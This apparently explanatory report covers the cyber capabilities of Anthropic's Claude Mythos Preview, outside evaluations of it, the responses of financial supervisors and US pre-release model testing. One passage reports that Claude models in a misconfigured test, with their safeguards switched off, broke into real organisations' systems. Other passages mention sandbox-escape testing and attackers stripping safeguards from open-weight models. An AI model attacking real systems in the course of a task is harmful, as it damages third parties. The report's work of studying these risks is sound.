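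AISI also estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes an expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, which take experts between 8 and 12 hours, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. A perfect score gives only a minimum for a model's ability, so these tests could not show how far Mythos Preview was above the old trend.

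All of these exercises were easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The Last Ones starts with the attacker already inside the network, has no defenders who respond and imposes no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. Other outside testers, whose results appear in the system card, found that the model could not discover a new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

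### Jump or trend?

The best estimate for exploits is still Epoch AI's, which combined about fifteen tests and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Even three months is a real jump, but ordinary progress would have delivered the same gain by the summer at the low end of that range, or by the following spring at the high end.

To look for a jump in general ability, Anthropic combined results from hundreds of tests into one score and drew one trend line for its earlier models and another for its later ones. The second line rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as the first, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break. The new model's score was also uncertain, because few tests were hard enough to measure it well. Since Mythos Preview was the last point on the line, Anthropic could not tell whether the faster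 pace would continue.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, the think tank that proposed reporting dual-use capabilities, argues that Opus 4.6 had already made a notable jump in February 2026. Someone who had followed that model closely would have found Mythos Preview less surprising in April than someone relying on the 2025 trend.

The evidence for a jump in the ability to find flaws is much weaker. Epoch AI knew of no public test that was still hard enough to measure this skill, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations published. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had begun to search much harder, helped by free credits from Anthropic. An older model might also have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running it.

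Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that the announcement came with a "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes." He was blunter in June, when he called the project a fantastic PR move in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and denied that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models did. He also complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

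Two pieces of evidence support him. The security company AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview also flagged five security flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but four turned out not to be security flaws and the fifth was minor. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was particularly better than earlier tools.

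AISLE's result shows less than it seems to, because recognising a flaw is different from finding it in a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them contains a serious flaw. A small model that always recognises the flaw but also wrongly flags 2% of the sound functions would produce about 200 false reports along with the real one, and somebody would have to check them all. Mythos Preview can often check its own suspicions by building a working exploit, and Epoch AI thinks fewer false reports and better ranking of flaws were probably its main advantages in this area. However, an attacker with plenty of time might be willing to check 201 reports from a cheap model.

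The curl result is harder to dismiss. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its developers had already used several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find. That fits Schneier's view that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests a larger jump. It fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, although it may have searched harder the second time.

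The reason for restricting the model still holds. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most worried that the model could build partial exploits and combine them into a complete attack. Outsiders also measured a clear jump in that skill.

### How long the lead lasted

Axios reports that Anthropic expected it would be 6 to 18 months before another company released a model with similar cyber abilities. AISI published results for a rival after 23 days.

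| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start to use Mythos Preview widely | −42 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model | 0 |
| 30 April | AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts | 23 |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, which finishes it in 1 of 10 attempts | 100 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, with a score of 100% on the exploit test ExploitBench | 149 |

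Whether GPT-5.5 had caught up depends on which version of Mythos Preview it is compared with. It was about level with the early version that AISI tested first, but Glasswing partners used a stronger one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead of trend. By mid-August, at least one publicly released model had matched the stronger version on The Last Ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models within the US standards agency NIST, reports that four publicly released models had finished the exercise, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. It does not name them, and some may be Anthropic's own. Astra's perfect score means a rival had caught up on exploits by early September at the latest. Anthropic's lead therefore lasted between three weeks and five months, depending on the measure, which is shorter than its own lowest estimate.

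Twenty-three days is very little time to repair software. Anthropic found that developers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and the median organisation in Verizon's study then took 43 days to install fixes for flaws that attackers were already using. Together, that is 57 days, not counting the time needed to find and confirm the flaw. If defenders had been able to start on 24 February, they would have had 65 days before AISI's report on GPT-5.5. This calculation is rough, and Anthropic learned the full extent of the ability only over the following weeks. Still, a confidential report to the government in early March could have more than doubled the warning time, which is a strong argument for requiring developers to report dangerous abilities they discover during internal use.

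A rival's model does not immediately give attackers the same ability, though. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave a less restricted version only to vetted defenders. Attackers gain more when a developer publishes a model's weights, because they can then remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between early August and early November 2026.

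AISI warns against assuming that open-weight models will match the latest capability jumps on schedule. Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish its weights by 27 July, illustrates why. It occasionally finished The Last Ones, but on ExploitBench it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about half of the 41 flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

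### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first progress report, mentions 2,000 bugs at the internet services company Cloudflare alone, 400 of them serious. Companies that owned the software could patch it quickly. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

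Open-source projects were much slower to fix flaws. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Security firms, with some help from Anthropic's staff, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real flaws and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

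Volunteers maintain much of this software, and they can't hire more people when reports pile up. Companies fixing their own code had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model sold to the public, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Money for maintainers might therefore have protected more people than a better model for finding flaws, and $4 million in donations looks small compared with up to $100 million in credits.

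The backlog remained after nearly five months. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws out of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Either way, fewer than 2% of the findings had been fixed. Patches for 18 of the flaws in the ledger were issued before Anthropic reported them.

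Garrity also found that the model overrates the severity of flaws. Where both the model's and the maintainers' ratings were available, the model had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. In April Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. Garrity's later figures are a good reason not to base a trigger on the number of serious flaws a developer says its model has found. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a larger programme that gives vetted security professionals three levels of access to its models.

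There is less evidence about attacks, apart from Garrity's earlier count, which found that one of the 126 published Glasswing flaws had been exploited. The release of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe, but it is a poor guide to what would happen without safeguards, because the public had the model only with them on. Epoch AI notes that some sceptics took comfort from the release.

The clearest cases of Claude models attacking real systems were accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic described cybersecurity tests in which it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, with their usual cyber safeguards switched off, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic asked METR to investigate independently and gave it access to transcripts and staff. The break-ins are some evidence that the models'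 skills carry over from practice networks to real ones, at least against weak defences.

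## Letters and emergency meetings by financial supervisors, April to November 2026

Financial supervisors were among the first authorities to respond to Claude Mythos Preview, and two US officials did so on the day Anthropic announced it. Supervisors could move quickly because they already had powers over the banks and did not need any over Anthropic. They could also issue supervisory letters, which set out what a supervisor expects of the firms it oversees and do not require a new rule.

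Supervisors had good reasons not to leave the matter to the banks. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) point out that a bank's own incentives may not lead it to spend as much on security as society needs. Banks also share cloud services, operating systems and payment networks, so an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to use it against many banks at once. Adrian and colleagues worry more about this shared exposure than about new kinds of attack.

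### The meeting at the US Treasury

On Tuesday 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest US banks at the Treasury's headquarters in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they summoned Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase could not attend. Bessent and Powell called the meeting at short notice, but many of the executives were already in town for a meeting of their lobby group.

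Nobody announced the meeting, and most of what the public knows about it comes from people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They said that Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos Preview and similar models and were taking precautions. Some added that Powell's presence was a sign of concern for the whole financial system, separate from the government's existing dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. The Treasury did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions about the meeting, and the Federal Reserve declined to comment.

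On 10 April Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox News that the government's precautions included Anthropic "agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision as its own. Without a record, outsiders cannot tell whether the government asked for the restriction or only welcomed it.

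Bessent and Powell also seem to have had little independent evidence. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement, and they may have seen unpublished government test results. But a week after the meeting, the Treasury's technology team was still seeking access to the model, according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*. AISI did not publish its results until 13 April. Evidence that came largely from the developer would be a poor basis for restricting anyone, but a private warning takes up only an afternoon of a few executives' time, so a modest probability of danger was enough to justify it.

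### A procedure for the next meeting

Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues that such meetings need rules, in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Shah wants the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, two other banking regulators and CISA to issue joint guidance with four parts:

- **Conditions.** A meeting is warranted when a credible technical assessment finds that a model is materially better than earlier technology at finding or exploiting flaws, when there is evidence that it has done so in software that supervised firms use, and when officials judge their normal channels inadequate.
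- **Attendance.** The most senior executive must come in person. The list would include systemically important banks, other financial institutions with that status, and major energy and healthcare organisations that the agencies select.
- **A written summary.** The agencies must send one to everyone who attended, by a fixed deadline. It can stay confidential, under the legal privilege that protects bank examinations.
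- **Duties afterwards.** Each organisation must pass the summary to its board's risk committee, document its response and include the findings in its regular cyber risk assessment.

The summary would protect the banks as well as the public. Shah describes three ways a bank that attended the 7 April meeting could face legal trouble if hackers later broke in. First, Delaware law requires directors to keep up a system that brings serious risks to the board, and directors who persistently ignore warning signs can be personally liable. No court has decided whether a private warning from the Treasury Secretary counts as such a sign. Second, securities rules from 2023 require public companies to disclose material cyber risks, so investors could claim that a bank's filings left out what its chief executive had heard. Third, the Federal Trade Commission can act against security practices that are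 unreasonable given what a firm knew. This third risk is smaller for banks than Shah implies, because the law exempts banks from the commission's own enforcement, but it would be real for a hospital or power company that attended a similar meeting.

In any of these cases, the two sides would have to argue about what Bessent and Powell said without a document to settle it.

Informality can be defended because opponents in a lawsuit can demand written records, and a record can act as a precedent that limits what a supervisor does next time. Officials may also speak more frankly, and call a meeting sooner, if no lawyer has to approve a text. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own versions of the meeting, which the agencies cannot correct. That is a convincing argument for the summary, since a page of confidential notes would take little time. The duties that would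 follow are harder to defend. Shah says that the guidance would not change any institution's obligations, but it would require organisations to take the summary to their boards, and agency guidance cannot normally create such a duty.

Officials could ignore the conditions or call a meeting when none had been met, so the conditions are not a trigger. They also cover only a model that is better than everything before it. GPT-5.5, which was only about level with the early version of Mythos Preview, would not have met the first condition. Neither would an equally strong model with weights that anyone could download, although it would give attackers the ability and matter far more to a bank. A better list would include the spread of a dangerous ability as well as its first appearance.

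### Six written responses

Supervisors elsewhere issued written warnings. In Australia, APRA (2026), which oversees the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, wrote first. ASIC, which licenses financial firms and polices markets, followed eight days later. In the UK, the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, then issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury.

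The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) sent banks a circular, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026). The city's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) wrote to the firms it regulates the same day, and Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) compares the two texts. For the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) set out its demands in a letter from the chair of its supervisory board, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026).

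| Date in 2026 | Days after Anthropic's announcement | Sender | Addressees | Main demands | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 23 | APRA | All the firms it regulates | Boards that understand AI, faster patching, fallbacks if an AI supplier fails | No new requirements, but a threat to enforce existing ones |
| 8 May | 31 | ASIC | All licensees and market participants | Twelve steps, including prompt patching and rehearsed incident plans | Boards must receive the letter; cyber resilience is a condition of the licence |
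| 15 May | 38 | FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | Regulated firms and market infrastructure | Repair flaws faster and in larger numbers, manage suppliers, recover quickly | No new expectations |
| 2 June | 56 | HKMA | Banks | Review defences, recovery plans and backups | Relies on existing requirements |
| 2 June | 56 | SFC | Securities firms and crypto-asset platforms | Detailed controls on patching, access and monitoring | Expects certain firms to adopt every measure on its list |
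| 7 July | 91 | ECB | Chief executives of the most significant banks | An action plan by 31 October | Relies on an EU regulation; supervisors will monitor progress |

By the time these documents came out, Mythos Preview was no longer the only model of its kind. APRA published its letter on the same day AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones. The delay did less harm than it might have, because the advice hardly depends on the specific model. ASIC calls its approach "model-agnostic", and Buch describes a long-term shift not tied to any single tool. A supervisor could therefore write most of such a letter in advance and send it within a day or two of a confirmed jump.

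APRA came close to doing this by accident. Its letter rests mainly on a late-2025 review of selected large banks, insurers and pension funds, done months before Mythos Preview existed. Most of the text is about firms' own use of AI, such as their dependence on a single supplier and boards that relied too heavily on vendors' presentations. The covering letter has one paragraph about attacks using models like Mythos. But the review had found that firms did not consistently patch their systems fast enough, a weakness that the new model made more dangerous.

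APRA wrote in the letter that it would "take stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, pursue enforcement" if firms failed to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. But it said in its press release that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage".

*APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*, by the Australian law firm Corrs, notes that a binding standard already requires each firm's security to be commensurate with the threats it faces, so APRA may not have needed new rules. When attackers gain a better tool, the legal duty rises automatically, without an amendment or a letter. This is an elegant way to prepare for capability jumps, but it is vague. A firm can't easily know how much more it has to do, and a letter can help with that.

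ASIC was blunter, with Commissioner Simone Constant warning that "the clock is at a minute to midnight." In an open letter, ASIC required every licensee to table the letter at its ultimate board and its risk committee, which Corrs describes as a documented obligation with an audit trail. Shah's proposal would have US banks do much the same after a private meeting. ASIC also pointed to its recent court victory over FIIG Securities, a bond dealer with poor cyber security. The case cost the firm 2.5 million Australian dollars, according to *The clock is at a minute to midnight* (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026).

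The British statement has the least legal weight of the six. A&O Shearman's *BoE, FCA and HMT joint statement on AI frontier models* (2026) dates it 15 May. The three authorities say in a footnote that they are bringing existing messages together and do not intend to introduce new expectations. They set no deadline and asked for no reply. Yet they made the strongest claim about the danger, that current models' cyber abilities already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve. AISI, part of the same government, had concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

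*Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks* (Murdoch and Ngui, 2026) reports that South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service met security officials from financial firms in mid-April. It also cites the Yonhap news agency's report that a second regulator called an emergency meeting on 15 April. Singapore's central bank told firms to find and close flaws, and later convened the chief executives of major institutions. According to Tech Wire Asia, the country's cyber agency wrote to the boards and senior leaders of critical infrastructure operators, asking for a board-level review of their defences.

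By 20 April, Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, had announced a task force for sharing intelligence and a framework for testing how banks recover from a successful attack. The framework was due for a first trial with selected banks in late 2026. The HKMA's June circular mostly left banks to decide whether their current controls were still good enough. The securities regulator, the SFC, was far more detailed. It wants firms to keep their lists of equipment and software current enough to decide on the same day which systems to protect first, and it expects online brokers and crypto-asset platforms to follow its whole list of measures. A list like this is probably more useful to a small broker with few security specialists than an instruction to review its own arrangements.

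The ECB was the slowest of the six and asked for the most. In mid-April, some European regulators complained that they lacked information, since most could not test the model (The Irish Times, *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, 2026). By the end of May, the ECB was pressing banks to make repairs faster (Pape, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, 2026). Buch's letter followed in July and called for a plan with concrete measures, resources, named responsibilities and timelines, under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has bound financial firms since January 2025. Each bank's supervisory team would then discuss the plan with the bank and monitor its progress.

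The letter also covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). All four banks had been invited to the meeting in Washington, where regulators had set no formal expectations by late May. They therefore had a written deadline from the ECB before they had one from their own supervisors.

The deadline fell 207 days after Anthropic's announcement and 58 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public. Buch also asked banks to take immediate measures. But if the purpose was to use the period when few people had such a model, a plan due in October came too late for most of it.

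The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the whole EU financial system, published a warning on the same day as the ECB's letter. On 31 July, the EU's securities, banking and insurance regulators jointly asked for consistent supervision of these risks (ESMA, 2026). Germany's regulator assigned extra staff to cyber risk, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats*. At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England and chair of the international Financial Stability Board, told the G20's finance ministers that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

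A bank subject to all six documents in the table would have received them within 68 days. Most of the advice in them is the same, but somebody at the bank still has to read each one, compare it with the others and report to the board, and that person may also be responsible for patching.

### A pause in US examinations

US regulators tried to reduce this burden. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 May that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were pausing some cyber examinations of the largest banks. Its anonymous sources said the banks needed time to strengthen their systems and regulators needed time to learn about the technology. The OCC was running its own trial of Mythos. The sources also said that examiners were still working with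 the banks on cyber issues and that a delay did not mean less oversight.

The argument for relief is sound but incomplete. Examinations take time from the specialists who find and fix flaws, and organisations were already struggling to keep up with urgent patches before April. The largest banks also had strong reasons of their own to act. Dimon said in May that he thought JPMorganChase had hundreds of people working on the problem full time. Examiners that month would probably have told the largest banks little they did not already know.

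On the other hand, an examination is one of the few ways to find out whether a bank is doing what its chief executive says. An attacker with a better tool would look for the same neglected systems that an examination finds. Pausing examinations is most dangerous at banks that are not working hard, and regulators cannot easily identify those banks without examining them.

The ECB faced the same problem as the US regulators and handled it better. Buch postponed an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to adjust inspections case by case, particularly in areas unrelated to the new threat. In return, each bank had to produce its action plan. The US regulators did not publicly explain which examinations they had paused, for how long, or what they wanted from the banks in exchange, so outsiders could not judge whether the pause was a sensible trade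 or just less supervision.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a letter to Bessent on 3 June that the government was weakening supervision just as the danger grew (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The Federal Reserve had decided in 2025 to cut its supervision staff by 30%, and CISA had lost almost a third of its workforce. Warren complained that after Mythos Preview appeared, Bessent and the banking agencies had kept to the same policies and "merely convened a meeting" with bank chiefs and asked Anthropic for access to the model.

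The letter also criticizes a rule that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed in October 2025. The rule would narrow the definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice, the basis on which examiners can force a bank to change. A weakness would count only if it was likely to cause material harm to the bank's finances, not if harm was merely possible or plausible.

This test is flawed because it conflicts with the rule for acting under uncertainty. Suppose a bank has a flaw with a 10% chance of causing a loss of $1 billion, and repairing it would cost $20 million. The expected loss is $100 million, five times the cost of the repair. Under the proposed definition, an examiner might be unable to insist on the repair, because the harm is not likely. Capability jumps make this worse, since nobody has good figures for the probability of an attack with a new tool, and regulators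 would have to show a high probability when they know least.

Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and the letter does not show that the staff cuts had weakened any particular bank's defences. Cyber weaknesses can also still be unsafe practices under the proposed rule. But a pause in examinations is easier to defend when the regulator clearly has enough staff to catch up afterwards.

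US regulators continued to rely mainly on existing powers. According to The Daily Record (2026), in June they were gathering information about banks' practices and were not restricting particular uses of AI. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, urged boards and managers in September to take an active part in preventing cyber incidents. Bowman also said that oversight should vary with a bank's size and complexity.

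### What firms did

The best evidence about firms' reactions comes from Australia. In June and July, APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations, ranging from large banks to mortgage brokers and technology suppliers. They published what they learned on 27 August in *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026).

Roundtable participants reported that boards were paying more attention to the threat, but for many of them the "crystallising moment" had been Anthropic's blog post about Mythos, not a letter from a regulator. These reports are fairly weak evidence, because firms have an incentive to sound diligent when describing their efforts to their own supervisors. The main message of the roundtables was that the industry still had to move from awareness to action. Defensive uses of AI that firms could govern, measure and run at scale remained limited.

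The paper's most practical suggestion is that boards should decide in advance who may shut a system down, when to do it and what to restore first. These decisions are small triggers that a firm sets for itself. APRA and ASIC treat it as a priority gap if a board would debate any key decision for the first time during an attack. Adrian and colleagues cite figures from the security firm CrowdStrike showing that in 2025 attackers took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they broke into to others on the same network. That is too little time to assemble a board.

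In the United States, several of the largest banks formed secretive teams to work with Mythos, and many dealt directly with intelligence agencies, according to Noonan and colleagues. The Treasury meeting probably explains little of this. JPMorganChase was already an Anthropic partner when Bessent and Powell sent their invitations, and it put hundreds of people on the problem even though its chief executive missed the meeting. Solomon said on 13 April that Goldman Sachs also had the model and was using it for defence. Access to the model and the list of flaws it produced probably changed these banks' behaviour more than a warning did.

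None of the supervisors' documents includes the figures that would settle the question, such as how long banks took to install urgent patches before and after April. The ECB may be able to provide better evidence, because it planned to compare the action plans that banks had to submit by 31 October and share its conclusions with the banks. However, those plans would show only what banks intended to do.

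Supervisors acted as though the problem was not under control. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported on 13 October that three leading US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI. They asked whether banks used Chinese technology, had AI agents defending their networks and could control systems that act with increasing independence. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing for better recovery plans. A senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months.

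CrowdStrike said in October that a person in China had likely used a Chinese-developed AI agent, together with Anthropic's Claude Code, to hack South Korean banks. South Korea's regulators had been among the first to call in security officials from their banks. The attack suggests that an early warning is not enough by itself, and that the attacker did not need Mythos Preview. It does not prove that the meetings were useless, because CrowdStrike's finding does not establish whether the banks had ignored any advice.

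### Banks and countries without access

Most financial firms could not use the model that their supervisors were warning them about. JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had it by mid-April. A Singaporean minister said the government had no access and knew of no local bank that did. Tech Wire Asia also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had not made the model available to European banks. Claims Journal (2026) quotes an executive who said firms like hers had to find and patch their weaknesses themselves.

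Some in the technology industry criticized this. Rob Thomas, an IBM executive, argued that scrutiny improves security more than concealment does. Jim Zemlin, who leads the Linux Foundation, belongs to Project Glasswing but said that the best security tools must not be limited to the few who have "the cash and the headcount".

Mythos itself would have been of limited use to many small banks. A bank that runs standard software gets most of its protection from the makers of that software, several of which were Anthropic's partners, and its main task is to install their patches promptly. Free help with patching would probably benefit such a bank more than a subscription to Mythos. At the roundtables, some of the larger Australian firms offered their smaller competitors advice and resources, and they ran workshops for them afterwards. No small bank was at the Treasury on 7 April, and Shah's list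 of required participants would not have included one either.

Banks in poorer countries are in a worse position. Adrian and colleagues explain that these banks depend on the same global software as everybody else but have less money, fewer skilled staff and weaker supervisors. They also rely more on small vendors for custom software, and those vendors tend to be slow to patch it. A partner such as Microsoft or Google cannot fix a program that a local company wrote for a handful of banks. AI tools are less effective against unfamiliar systems, which gives custom software some protection, but Adrian and colleagues expect the gap in defences to matter more as attack tools spread.

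Supervisors without access to a new model must judge it from benchmark scores and the developer's own account, and Adrian and colleagues warn that both can mislead. Mythos Preview had already scored 100% on a standard hacking test, so a supervisor who relied on that test could miss the next jump in capability.

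## Government access to models before release, 2024 to October 2026

Britain's AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, can test some models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers, so the two governments do not always have to rely on a developer's account of what a new model can do. Pre-release access gives a government its best chance of learning of a capability jump in time to act.

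### Testing by agreement

Government access to models before release grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers accepted that governments should test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the first US agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the two older agreements continue, renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

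The US body has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By October news reports were calling the body CAISSI, and NIST's official page is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most documents from before that autumn use CAISI.

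Under the agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Staff from other agencies can take part through a taskforce called TRAINS, which included more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. One of them is the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and spies on foreign communications. Some testing can take place on classified systems.

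By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of models that were still unreleased. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the UK institute's, according to an Associated Press report carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The findings go to other agencies and to the developer, which decides whether to change the model. Few findings are made public, and those that are appear late. The two institutes' first joint report, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Apart from joint work with AISI, the only assessments of named models in NIST's list of the centre's publications are of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

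Congress began asking in August 2026 why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, and in November the Associated Press still described it as having stopped. The pause was at least not permanent, since the same list includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August, and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027.

Neither institute can demand access to a model, order a fix or block a release. The Associated Press compares CAISI with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and then sets standards for carmakers. But CAISI can test a model before release only if its developer agrees. Five companies had agreements by May, but Meta and the Chinese developers did not. CAISI therefore tested the Chinese models after release, when anyone could download the weights.

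The centre has also lacked stable leadership. One director lasted a few days in April and the next resigned in July, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a Wall Street Journal report that a White House directive curbed the centre's work in June. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). Some people expect the move to bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. A House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)), which would at least make it harder to abolish or rename.

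### Executive Order 14409

The announcement of Mythos Preview started an argument inside the US government over who should test AI models. In early May the White House was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local agencies used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, both wanted the job. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reports that a draft order from later that month appeared to favour the spy agencies. The White House shelved the draft, which would have given the government 90 days with a model.

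Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it. NIST, CAISI's parent, is only consulted on the design. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models pass, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.

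The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- choose those partners together with the government, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

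Coverage depends only on a model's hacking ability. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into software would not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

The order is only a partial trigger. Officials set the condition in advance, but when a model meets it, nothing happens unless the developer agrees. The order also says that this part of it cannot be used to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department had used one such power, export controls, to force two Anthropic models offline.

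Joint choice of partners had some precedent. In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, partly for national security reasons. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House also doubted Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The government was therefore acting partly as a customer protecting its own access. It could use a say over partners for the same purpose again, and nothing in the order prevents this.

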